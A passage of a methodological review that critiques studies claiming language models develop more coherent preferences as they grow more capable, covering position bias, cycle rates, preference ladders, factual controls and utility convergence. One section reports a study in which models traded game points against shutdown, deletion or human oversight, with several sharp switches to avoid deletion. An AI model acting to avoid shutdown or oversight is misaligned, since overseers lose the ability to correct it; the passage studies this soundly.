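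When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with a bias of at least 200 points on the questions, the cycle trend weakened to r = −0.60, and the rank correlation, at −0.43, was no longer statistically significant. All six excluded models lacked reasoning, and four were among the six least capable. With the 14 remaining models, the 95% confidence interval around −0.60 runs from about −0.86 to −0.10, so the results are compatible with anything from almost no trend to a stronger one than in the full sample.

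Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered result because they count a cycle as incoherent whatever its cause. This makes sense for some practical purposes, since a trader who controls the order of the offers could also exploit cycles caused by position bias. But if we want to know whether preferences become more orderly, it would be better to ask about each pair in both orders and correct for the bias than to ignore it or drop the affected models.

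The trend also partly compares reasoning models with non-reasoning ones, because the 11 models with reasoning have an average index score of 42, compared with 26 for the nine without it. Looking at the cycle trend within each group would be useful.

The trend held when Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other capability measures. The correlations with the log cycle rate on the Quora-style questions were all between −0.64 and −0.82. LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes on free-form answers, gave −0.70, so the correlation does not require a shared lettered format. The strongest correlation was with GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, but this covered only 15 of the models.

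Changing the index removes letters from the capability measure but not from the preference test, so weaker models may still produce more cycles if they have more trouble with letters. The models' release dates correlated with their cycle rates at −0.69, so other changes in how developers build and train models could also contribute.

Wang and colleagues do not adjust the cycle rate for preference strength, although sharper choices alone could explain both trends. They have published the models' responses, so other researchers could simulate the cycle rate expected from each model's fitted utilities and position bias, and check whether the difference between the real and simulated rates changes with capability.

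Some of their other findings suggest that weaker models already have a recognisable order of preference. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, and all 20 strongly avoided requests for recommendations and ethical judgements. The median rank correlation between two models' preferences over question categories was 0.79. If a weak model has much the same broad preferences as a strong one but produces more cycles between individual questions, noise or poor handling of the questions may be hiding an order it already has.

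Poor handling of the question could also explain part of a trend in what models prefer. The gap between how often a model chose the short version for tedious tasks and for creative ones was larger in more capable models. A model that chose purely by position would pick the short version half the time for both, so it would show no gap.

### When a high correlation with capability is a warning

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) treats a high correlation with capability as a warning sign for safety benchmarks. It warns that a benchmark presented as a measure of safety may instead measure general capability, which would let a developer present a more capable model as a safety improvement. Six of the researchers also worked on *Utility Engineering*.

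They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score, weighting the benchmarks to make the models' combined scores differ as much as possible. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark. They consider correlations below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

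By this standard, coherence scores look much like capability benchmarks. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, held-out fit correlates with MMLU at about 0.76, and in Wang and colleagues' study, the cycle rate has a rank correlation of −0.65 with capability. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different models and measures of capability.

However, Ren and colleagues were asking whether a benchmark measures progress beyond what more capable models achieve anyway. Mazeika and colleagues claim that coherent values emerge as models become more capable, so they would expect coherence scores to correlate highly with capability. We would expect the same correlation if the scores mostly measured how well models handle the question, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

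A trait can also correlate with capability without being an ability. Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, became worse with capability, with a correlation of −66.8% on a scale where higher scores are safer. That is about as strong as the correlation for cycles, though sycophancy is not a skill. If values develop through capability, controlling for capability could remove a real effect.

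Ren and colleagues separate accuracy from calibration. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also depends on accuracy. It is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but in a simple right-or-wrong version of the score, the first gets 0.24 and the second gets 0.09, where lower is better. On MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

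Cycle rates have a similar problem because they combine disorder in a model's preferences with randomness and position bias. A better score would average the log-odds over both orders of the options, then measure how much of their departure from 50–50 a single ranking explains. If this score still rose with capability, a fixed bias towards one position or letter could not be the reason, but weaker models might still have misunderstood the options.

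## Are models coherent once they have shown that they understand the options?

A comprehension check helps most when it uses the same options and answer format as the preference questions. Ajayi and colleagues built such a check into their study by having a model write better and worse versions of each outcome they took from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Most readers could rank the versions of one outcome, so a model that ranks them the same way has probably understood them.

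### Seven versions of one outcome

Ajayi and colleagues call each set of versions a ladder. It has seven steps from worst to best, with the original outcome in the middle. In one example from their slides, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. In version 1 the person feels only a flicker of contentment, and in version 7 they are happier than they have ever been.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions, and human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders. A ladder stayed in if GPT-5.5 chose the better version in at least 95% of direct comparisons, put all seven shuffled versions in exactly the right order, and did not find strong evidence that the steps changed more than the intended property. One hundred ladders met all three conditions.

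The last condition was lenient, because Ajayi and colleagues kept ladders with inconclusive results. Of the 146 ladders, only 9 clearly passed, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. At least 91 of the final 100 are therefore inconclusive, and some of their steps may change something else that matters to the choice.

### From comprehension to coherence

The tested models first compared the versions within each ladder. Seven versions make 21 pairs, or 42 questions when each pair appears in both orders. The models answered between 90.8% and 99.4% of these questions correctly, whereas a model that always answered "A" would get 50%. Answering them requires the same skills as answering a preference question, namely reading the options and handling their letter labels.

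Ajayi and colleagues then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, such as one alligator being saved from death. They asked each model about each pair twenty times, ten in each order, and recorded how often it chose the ladder version. A ladder's seven win rates against one fixed statement form a curve, and each model has 3,000 curves.

If a model prefers version 5 to version 4, and version 4 to saving the alligator, it should also prefer version 5 to saving the alligator. Choosing the alligator would make its preferences cyclic. The main score is therefore the share of curves that never fall from one version to the next. It averaged 59.5% across 16 configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. Where the table gives a pair of percentages, the first is without reasoning and the second is with it.

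| Model | Direct comparisons correct | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8 / 98.5 | 25.3 / 58.2 | 86.1 / 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4 / 99.2 | 54.1 / 74.3 | 82.3 / 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 99.0 / 99.4 | 41.3 / 58.6 | 77.2 / 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 / 98.2 | 76.0 / 80.1 | 63.5 / 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 98.6 / 97.5 | 79.5 / 70.7 | 79.1 / 75.8 |
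| Nemotron-3-Super | 97.7 / 94.2 | 71.9 / 74.0 | 89.6 / 74.3 |
| Mistral Small (with reasoning only) | 98.9 | 59.8 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (no reasoning) | 95.9 | 60.0 | 81.5 |
| Ministral-3B (no reasoning) | 90.8 | 58.2 | 83.6 |
| GLM-4.5 Base (no reasoning) | not measured | 10.1 | 87.4 |

The last column comes from the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which looks for an overall rise along the ladder and tolerates dips on the way.

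Misunderstanding the ladders can't explain most of the falls. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Standard answered all 42 direct questions correctly on 70 of the ladders, yet 58.7% of its curves fell somewhere. Even if every curve on the other 30 ladders fell, at least 41% of the curves on these 70 must have fallen. Across the 15 configurations with both scores, we calculate a correlation of only 0.15 between direct accuracy and the share of curves that never fall.

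But the direct comparisons are easier than the main task. Two versions of the same outcome share most of their content, so a model only has to notice which one has more of the good thing. The main task requires weighing unlike things, such as ten minutes of happiness and an alligator's life. There is also no separate check that the model understood the 30 fixed statements.

Wording may also matter. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve for happiness against the alligator falls twice, from version 3 to version 4 and from version 6 to version 7. Version 4 is the short original sentence, while its neighbours are longer and more vivid. If falls were unusually common at version 4 across all the ladders, that would suggest style is partly responsible.

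### Capability and size

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not appear to emerge from capability. In the GPT-5.4 family, Mini scores higher than both the smaller Nano and the larger Standard, with or without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much less capable model, scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. The researchers speculate that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, might make the smaller model more coherent, but did not test this.

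This is evidence against the idea that coherence simply rises with capability, although it doesn't directly contradict the original trend. The smallest model here has 3 billion parameters, compared with 0.5 billion in Mazeika and colleagues' study, so an improvement confined to the weakest models wouldn't show up. Six of the 16 configurations also come from one family. More importantly, the score depends on both how decisive a model is and how consistent its choices are with one another.

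### Flat curves and chance

A curve passes if it never falls, so a flat curve passes. This is often reasonable. If the fixed statement is far better than anything on the ladder, a coherent model should choose it every time, so the win rate of the ladder version should be zero throughout.

A model that always answers "A" would also produce flat curves, at 50%. The direct comparisons would reveal this if the model did it on every question, but not if it did it only when the options were hard to compare.

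The following analysis is ours, not Ajayi and colleagues'. The table gives the chance that a curve never falls when the model ignores the version completely.

| Possible win rates at each step | Chance of never falling |
|---|---|
| Seven different values in random order | 0.02% |
| 0%, 50% or 100%, from one coin toss per option order | 3.1% |
| 0% or 100%, equally likely | 6.3% |
| 0% or 100%, one nine times as likely as the other | 54% |
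| 0% or 100%, one nineteen times as likely as the other | 74% |

Seven different values can appear in 5,040 orders, and only one of them rises all the way. If each value is 0 or 1, there are 128 possible curves, and the 8 that never fall are those in which all the zeros come before all the ones. When the model chooses the ladder version with probability q at each step, the chance is

q⁷ + q⁶(1 − q) + … + (1 − q)⁷.

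This rises quickly as q approaches 0 or 1. A model with strong, fixed reactions to the 30 statements could therefore score over 50% even if its answers did not depend on the version.

Randomness affects this score as well as the cycle rate. Suppose the true win rates for two neighbouring versions are 40% and 50%. With twenty independent answers for each, the observed rates will be in the wrong order about one time in five. If the true rates are 0% and 100%, this never happens.

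Ajayi and colleagues report running every trial at temperature 0, which removes most of this sampling noise in models that answer without reasoning. The ten repeats of a prompt then mostly give the same answer, and win rates cluster at 0%, 50% and 100%. But a choice between nearly equal options then counts as much as a clear preference, as it does when models are matched at low randomness.

A win rate can fall without a preference cycle. When it drops from 100% to 50%, the model has usually changed its answer in one of the two orders, which could be position bias. When it drops from 90% to 80%, the model still favours the ladder version, and the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use allows such drops if the two versions have different variances.

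Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its curves as notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves never fall, but only 58.0% rise significantly, so at least 22% never fall but don't rise significantly either. If all the curves that don't rise significantly also never fall, then only 66% of the curves that do rise significantly never fall. Under the same assumption, the figure for GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning is 74%. We can't tell from these figures which model follows the ladders more faithfully.

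Across all 16 configurations, the share of curves that never fall correlates at −0.54 with the share that rise significantly. If both mainly measured how well choices follow the ladder, we would expect them to increase together. Calculating the share that never fall only among curves that change would avoid much of the problem.

### A pretrained model scored differently

GLM-4.5 Base, the only model tested that had no post-training, scored 10.1%, while the post-trained GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored 79.5% without reasoning. In their slides, Ajayi and colleagues take this as strong support for the view that a pretrained model contains many possible personas and that post-training selects among them.

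However, they scored the base model from its log-probabilities and the others from the letters they produced. Log-probabilities give a precise value for each version, so ties are rare and even the smallest dip makes a curve fail. If the hybrid model always gives the same letter, its curve is flat and passes even when the underlying probabilities dip. When all the values differ, a score of 10.1% is about 500 times the chance level.

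The other measures also suggest that the base model's dips are small. Ajayi and colleagues fit each curve with the closest curve that never reverses direction, then calculate how much of the variation the fit explains. The average for GLM-4.5 Base is 96.4%, the second highest of any configuration. Because this measure also accepts falling curves, their appendix describes the base model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction. However, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which counts only rises, finds a significant rise in 87.4% of the base model's curves.

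The idea of many personas doesn't predict falling curves either, if the personas agree on which versions are better. Each persona would then choose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones, and the average of curves that never fall also never falls. Personas could still disagree about some of the 29 ladders on US politics.

A fairer comparison would use the base model's more likely letter in each order, or log-probabilities from both models. Without such a comparison, the gap between 10.1% and 79.5% is weak evidence of how much post-training changes a model's preferences.

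### The trend and prediction tests

Ajayi and colleagues anticipate the objection that one small dip is enough to fail a curve. They answer that the models clearly respond to the versions, so an uninformative ladder can't explain the low scores. On average, 77.2% of curves rise significantly, and the best-fitting curve without reversals explains about 93% of the variation.

The trend test probably overstates the evidence because it treats the twenty answers to each pair as independent. If the ten repeats in each order are identical, we estimate that a model tossing a coin for each prompt would show a significant rise in about 30% of its curves, rather than the intended 5%. The observed 77.2% is still well above 30%.

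Their prediction test avoids this problem. For each ladder, they fit a logistic regression to 80% of the pairs, using the version number and the identity of the fixed statement to predict which option the model chooses. They test it on the remaining pairs, then repeat the procedure 200 times with the version numbers shuffled. All twenty answers to a pair stay together, so repeated answers can't make the result look more certain than it is.

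The predictions were significantly more accurate than the shuffled ones for about 95% of ladders. Accuracy here means the chance that the regression gives a higher probability to an answer that chose the ladder version than to one that did not, so guessing scores 50%. Accuracy averaged 91.8%, compared with 66.4% after shuffling. The shuffled figure exceeds 50% because some fixed statements are chosen often whichever version they are compared with. Shuffled accuracy is highest for Claude Opus 4.6, at about 76%, which fits its flat curves.

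Together, these tests are convincing evidence that the models' choices depend on how good the ladder outcome is. We can't tell from them whether the remaining falls come from disordered values or from close calls, wording and position. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring versions, in which case a fall would be a fault of the ladder.

They also argue that random imprecision would spread the falls evenly over topics. Without reasoning, the average share of curves that never fall was 68% for life and species but only 38% for personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. But the comparison uses four ladders for the first topic and three for the second, and religion, another low-scoring topic, has just one. Close calls could also be more common in some topics than others.

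### What reasoning changes

Reasoning raised the share of never-falling curves in five of the six models tested with and without it. The gains were large for GPT-5.4 Nano, Mini and Standard, at 32.9, 20.2 and 17.3 percentage points. They were only 4.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.1 for Nemotron, and the share fell by 8.8 points for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, since Nano with reasoning outscores Standard without it. That holds for GPT-5.4, but the other three models show little sign of a general effect.

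Better understanding of the ladders is probably not the cause. Nano's direct accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, and Nemotron's dropped by 3.5 points even though its share of curves that never fall went up. *BrainBench* (2026), which used different questions, found that extended thinking improved common-sense accuracy by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but reduced it in several categories. Reasoning could still help a model compare different kinds of outcomes, which neither test measures.

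A lower sampling temperature is not a good explanation either, because the models without reasoning already ran at temperature 0. OpenAI does not accept a temperature setting for GPT-5.4 when reasoning is on, so those runs presumably used the default and were, if anything, more random. Reasoning may instead have made the answers depend less on the order of the options. Wang and colleagues found less position bias in reasoning models, and if answers changed less often when the options were reordered, there would be fewer drops from 100% to 50%.

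Reasoning may also have made the curves flatter, since the share with a significant rise fell in all six models. For example, a model might reason that any benefit to a human outweighs an alligator's life, and then choose the human every time. From the published totals, we can calculate the lowest and highest possible pass rates among curves that rise significantly, which leaves out the flat ones. For Nano, the share of these curves that pass by never falling is at most 29% without reasoning and at least 46% with it, so some of its improvement must come from following the ladders more consistently. For Mini and Standard, the possible ranges overlap, so flat curves could account for the whole gain.

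Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out an order the model already has, because the gains were larger on topics where choices were already fairly coherent. For GPT-5.4 Standard, the share of curves that never fall rose from 56% to 90% on life and species but only from 7% to 10% on religion. They argue that if reasoning created order, it should help most where choices are least coherent. By the same argument, however, comparing the GPT-5.4 models suggests that reasoning does create order, because Nano had the lowest score and gained the most.

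The two conditions also differ in more than the reasoning setting. Without reasoning, the prompt asks for only a letter, whereas OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* advises developers who turn reasoning off to encourage the model to think or outline its steps first. With reasoning, the prompt tells the model to take its time, but Ajayi and colleagues limited the GPT-5.4 models to 150 or 200 tokens of output and the others to 3,000. If that limit includes the reasoning, it may have cut off some of the longest answers. The analysis leaves out answers without a readable choice, so difficult comparisons could be missing from these scores.

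### Trade-offs involving the model itself

A stricter definition of coherence produces even lower scores. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models to choose 1, 2 or 3 in a game whose stated goal was to maximise points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 earned three points but brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or human oversight, with a strength from 0 to 10. In a sixth scenario there was no penalty, but choosing 2 earned free time. The researchers collected 50 answers at each strength.

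Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario met the paper's criterion for coherence, which required a model to change its choices substantially as the strength increased, without reversing direction. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off, and the remaining 26 showed none.

A flat curve counts against a model here, although it would pass in the ladder study. Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices did not change with the strength of the penalty in any of the six scenarios, so Mikaelson and colleagues recorded no trade-off in any of them. But a model that always takes three points may be doing what the prompt asks, and its choices are consistent with valuing points more than avoiding any of the penalties.

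Their classification also favours models that answer with little randomness. GPT-4o's choices under capability restrictions varied by 90 percentage points across the scale, but they counted this as a weak trade-off because the change was uneven. With 50 answers at each strength, two neighbouring strengths that both had a true rate of 50% would appear in the wrong order 46% of the time by chance. Four of the five coherent results are sharp switches, three of them in response to possible deletion.

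The only check on comprehension is at strength 0, where the prompt states that there is no penalty, so a model should take the three points. This catches models that react to words like "shutdown" regardless of the stated strength, but a model that always chooses 3 passes even if it doesn't understand the scale. Mikaelson and colleagues don't use the result to exclude any models. From their published regression, we calculate that GPT-4o would take the three points only about 10% of the time at a shutdown strength of 0, but they still classify its responses to shutdown as a weak trade-off.

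The prompt about capability restrictions is confusing because it defines its scale in terms of shutdown, with 0 meaning no shutdown time and 10 the longest shutdown imaginable. Mikaelson and colleagues placed only one of the 48 responses in their highest category, a smooth and substantial trade-off, and it was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to this prompt. Asking the model directly whether, for example, a restriction of strength 7 is worse than one of strength 3 would have helped to establish how it interpreted the numbers.

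## Do the same measures rise when no values are at stake?

Factual questions can control for the part of the trend that comes from general skill. We can ask a model which of two cities has more people, or which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life (the time in which half of a sample decays), and calculate the same cycle rate, decisiveness and held-out fit as when it chooses between a kayak and a horse. The model still has to read two options and return a letter, but we learn nothing about its values from the answers.

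### Facts as a control

We would give the same models questions about facts and questions about preferences, using the same template and equal numbers of options, pairs and answers for both. We would then compare how fast cycles become rarer with capability in the two sets of answers.

If the slopes were equal, the trend in preferences would not by itself be evidence of values, because it would be no stronger than the trend on questions that don't involve values. Models could still have values, since values and knowledge could develop at the same pace. A steeper slope for preferences would mean that something specific to preference questions improves with capability. That could be values or the effect of preference tuning, which teaches models much more about which outcomes sound better than about factual subjects such as isotopes.

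Factual questions have a correct ranking, so a model that answers accurately has to be coherent. Suppose a model gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and the correct order is x, y, z. The answers form a cycle if the model gets only the pair x and z wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or if it gets only that pair right, which has probability e²(1 − e). Together,

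P(cycle) = e(1 − e).

This gives cycle rates of 24% at an accuracy of 60%, 9% at 90% and 1% at 99%. But coherence does not require accuracy, since a model that always follows the same wrong ranking of cities has no cycles. Factual questions have an answer key that can distinguish such a model from an accurate one, but there is no answer key for preferences.

The formula also shows that the slope depends on how hard the facts are. Raising accuracy from 60% to 90% makes cycles 2.7 times rarer, while raising it from 90% to 99% makes them nine times rarer. On the logarithmic scale that Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use, the second change looks more than twice as steep. A fair control would therefore need facts of varying difficulty, ideally matched to preference pairs on which a mid-range model is equally decisive.

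Researchers could also keep the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and change only the question, for example by asking which of two outcomes would affect more people. The model would have to understand the same descriptions as in the preference test, so harder descriptions could not explain a difference between the two slopes.

### Cities, isotopes, jokes and moral dilemmas

Nobody appears to have run this control over the full range of models in the original trend. Chawla and colleagues come closest. They tested seven open-weight models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks are factual and cover the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In the other two, the models chose the funnier of two jokes or which person a runaway car should hit. The car task comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's judgements about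 such dilemmas.

Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in a task, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels. The researchers then tested strong stochastic transitivity, the rule described earlier for choices with equal noise. For example, if a model chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, it must choose x over z at least 70% of the time. If it does so only 55% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points.

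Some shortfalls arise by chance even when a model has one ranking. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues scored each item by the average rate at which it wins its comparisons. They then fitted a rising curve that turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability, simulated 1,000 datasets from it, and subtracted the average simulated shortfall from the real one. The excess is the disorder that noise around a single ranking does not explain. They also repeated the calculation separately for each wording and order, so that mixing different prompts could not produce the excess.

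These separate calculations give an average excess of 2.3 percentage points for cities, 2.7 for jokes, 4.1 for half-lives and 6.3 for moral dilemmas. (The half-life average leaves out Qwen 3.6 35B, which has no published figure.) Jokes are a matter of taste, yet the models ranked them about as consistently as cities. Models with more disorder about cities also had more disorder about jokes, with a correlation of 0.92, or 0.73 without OLMo 3 7B, which had the most disorder on both. The correlation between cities and moral dilemmas was only 0.29. These figures are rough because there are only seven models, but they suggest that a general weakness causes much of the disorder about jokes and less of the disorder about moral dilemmas.

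Two pairs of models, each from a single developer, allow a very small version of the control. From Gemma 3 12B to the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B, the excess fell on every task, from 2.4 to 1.1 points for cities, 4.1 to 3.1 for half-lives, 2.8 to 1.1 for jokes and 8.6 to 3.3 for moral dilemmas. From Qwen 2.5 14B to Qwen 3.6 35B, it fell from 3.0 to almost zero for cities and from 3.8 to 1.7 for jokes, but rose from 3.9 to 8.6 for moral dilemmas. In both families, answers about both cities and jokes became more orderly, as we would expect from a general improvement, while the results for moral dilemmas moved in opposite directions.

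These comparisons have two weaknesses. The newer Qwen model's runs took 89 hours and the older model's took half an hour on the same number of processors, so the newer model probably reasoned at length before answering. The excess also depends on how random a model's choices are, because a model that splits every pair close to 50–50 can't have large shortfalls.

Almost every model failed the significance test on almost every task, but this is less informative than it sounds because, with so many answers, even tiny departures from the curve are significant. On the cities task, Qwen 3.6 35B failed with an excess of 0.02 percentage points. The curve is also an approximation, and by the researchers' derivation it works best when the items' underlying scores are close together. An item can't win more than 100% of its comparisons, so the win rates understate how far ahead a city like New York is.

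### Which models does the test rule out?

Random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if every option has the same noise, as in the version that Nutter and colleagues fit, where each outcome has a standard deviation of 1. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy it, but Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate variance for each outcome, and their model can violate it.

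Suppose that AIs gaining citizenship in Japan has a mean utility of 2, a kayak 1 and a horse 0. The standard deviation is 3 for citizenship and 0.5 for the other two. The Thurstonian formula then gives these probabilities:

- citizenship over the kayak: Φ(1 / √9.25) = 63%
- the kayak over the horse: Φ(1 / √0.5) = 92%
- citizenship over the horse: Φ(2 / √9.25) = 74%

The last figure is 18 points below the 92% minimum that strong stochastic transitivity requires. The mean utilities still form a valid ranking. The shortfall arises because the utility of citizenship varies so much between draws that it often falls below that of the horse.

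A violation of strong stochastic transitivity therefore doesn't refute the model in *Utility Engineering*. That model implies a weaker rule: if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z at least half the time. This holds because the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the variances. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a similar standard for judgements about seven moral principles. In its weak utility model, choices must follow one fixed order at least half the time in each pair.

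GPT-OSS 20B's cycle in the runaway-car dilemmas breaks the weaker rule too. Chawla and colleagues mention a test of that rule, but their table of controls reports only the strong rule and one other measure. Each model's share of triples with cyclic majorities on each task would be better evidence on whether the Thurstonian model fails.

### How many rankings?

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings, in which each answer comes from one ranking drawn at random. They summarise the weights π₁, π₂, … as an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). This equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. For human answers to the moral dilemmas, the weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives 2.6. The table shows the results for the language models, and a dagger (†) marks fits the researchers flagged as unreliable.

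| Model | Cities | Half-lives | Jokes | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.9 | 1.0 | 3.5† | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.6† | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.8† |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.1 | 3.0† | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Gemma 4 31B needs one ranking for cities, half-lives and moral dilemmas but about three for jokes. Other models need several even for facts. On average, the factual tasks need 2.3 rankings and the moral dilemmas and jokes need 2.4, so the number of rankings hardly depends on whether the question has a correct answer.

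For facts, the extra rankings come from confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, as opposed to value pluralism, where one model holds several coherent moral outlooks. But both produce the same kind of data, and the researchers tell them apart by the subject of the questions. A model that is confused about what some of the moral dilemmas involve could also appear to have several outlooks.

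A single ranking is not evidence of knowledge either. One ranking is enough for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, although the model has the largest excess of any on that task, at 7.7 points. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with too little knowledge collapse onto one uninformative ranking.

The counts are uncertain. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so counts near five are doubtful. For cities and jokes, the method found several rankings in most models, but the extra rankings improved predictions of held-out answers very little. Chawla and colleagues say the gains were small because these fits were close to a single ranking, but that doesn't match their counts. They also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like multiple rankings.

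### Consistent answers from shortcuts

A model can also give consistent answers without using what it knows. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to make comparisons on ten attributes, including river length, mountain height and university enrolment. They also asked each model for the numbers, so they could check whether a model comparing the Danube and the Nile picked the river it had said was longer.

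The models' direct comparisons often disagreed with their own numbers. Every model would have answered considerably more comparisons correctly if it had gone by the numbers it gave. Larger models made more accurate direct comparisons but did not always give more accurate numbers. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than much larger models but still did worse on comparisons.

To find out what the models relied on instead, Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues: which item came first, which was more popular (by page views), and which was closer in meaning to words like "longest". Because such cues can correlate with the right answer (famous mountains tend to be tall), they built a balanced set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was almost twice as high when the correct item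 was in the position the model favoured. Popularity raised accuracy by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.25, and word association by about 1.05 to 1.15. For the smallest models, a simple regression on the three cues predicted choices better than the models' own numbers did.

A model that always picked the more famous city would have no cycles and a perfect held-out fit, like the alphabetical rule described earlier, but its "utilities" would measure fame. But relying on position lowers coherence. Position was the strongest of the three cues in every model, so a model that relied on it less would become more coherent about facts even if it learned no new ones.

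Lehmann and colleagues' results suggest that factual coherence rises with size, although they didn't count cycles. The numbers a model gives always form a ranking, and the larger models' answers followed that ranking more closely. The 32-billion-parameter models were also more selective, tending to follow their numbers when the two values were far apart and their estimates were accurate, while the smallest models showed almost no such pattern. Reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 points, but in many cases the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

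The same could be true of preferences. A small model might have a ranking of outcomes but often choose by the position of the options instead. Researchers could test this by asking a model to rate each outcome separately, say from 0 to 100, and checking whether its choices agree with its ratings. If small models' ratings were as orderly as those of large ones, the trend in cycles would mostly reflect how well a model uses its ranking.

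The stability of the answers doesn't distinguish values from mistaken beliefs either. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o makes the same factual mistakes when the wording or language of a prompt changes. GPT-4o's utilities are similarly stable, but a consistent error about Denver would be too. When Wolfram and Schein used substantially different prompts that relied on the same information, the answers often disagreed. An equivalent test for preferences would compare forced choices with ratings, or with choices the model makes while carrying out a task.

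### What predicts a fitted utility?

Researchers don't seem to have tested whether the sentiment, length or familiarity of an outcome's description predicts its fitted utility in the data from *Utility Engineering*. The regression on cues would be easy to adapt, but good outcomes are usually described in positive words, so testing sentiment would require a balanced set of descriptions. This set would include good outcomes in grim language, such as "no one dies in the deadly flood", and bad ones in cheerful language, such as "the dictator celebrates a glorious victory". A model that judged outcomes by the sentiment of their wording would get these wrong, even if its choices were coherent.

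Wang and colleagues did something similar for questions that models choose to answer. They had the models label 514 questions on 15 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. If two questions were otherwise similar, a model would choose the obscene one about 7% of the time, the one where an honest answer would be unwelcome about 14% of the time, and the one that allowed a very helpful answer about 76% of the time. Models also preferred well-written questions and ones with a distressed tone, so they weren't just choosing positive language.

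Some of these features, such as spelling and style, are surface cues, but a person might also care about others, such as the chance of hurting someone with an honest answer. The labels are also uncertain, since agreement between the models that assigned them was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Wang and colleagues replaced each model's own labels with consensus labels, the new estimates correlated with the old ones at only 0.64.

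Familiarity may help explain why nearly every model prefers the "leisure" questions. A language model wrote those, whereas real Quora users wrote the others. Models would show the same result if they preferred the topics, the more polished wording, or text that resembles a model's own output. Rewriting the Quora questions in the style of the leisure questions would help separate these explanations.

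### Why the utilities of capable models agree

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities. They calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of models' utilities, which equals the correlation if the utilities average zero. As MMLU scores rose, this similarity rose, and utilities varied less among models with similar scores. They call this utility convergence and suggest that overlapping pretraining data helps drive it.

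Less noise in the measurements would produce the same pattern. Measurement error weakens correlations according to the attenuation formula,

r_observed = r_true × √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where r_true is the correlation between the two models' real rankings. The reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of the variation in each model's fitted utilities that do not come from measurement error. Suppose every pair of models agrees at 0.9, but the reliability is 0.3 for weak models and 0.95 for strong ones. The observed correlation would be 0.27 between two weak models, 0.48 between a weak and a strong one, and 0.86 between two strong ones. This would look like convergence although the models agreed equally well all along.

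Random variation between samples is probably not enough to make the utilities this unreliable. In Mazeika and colleagues' setup, each outcome appears in about 36 pairs and so in about 720 answers. We estimate that if a model's answers typically split 58–42 within a pair, the reliability would be about 0.94, and that a reliability of 0.3 would require splits of about 51–49. Position bias and sensitivity to wording could lower the reliability further, especially in weak models. Mazeika and colleagues did not report wording checks for those models.

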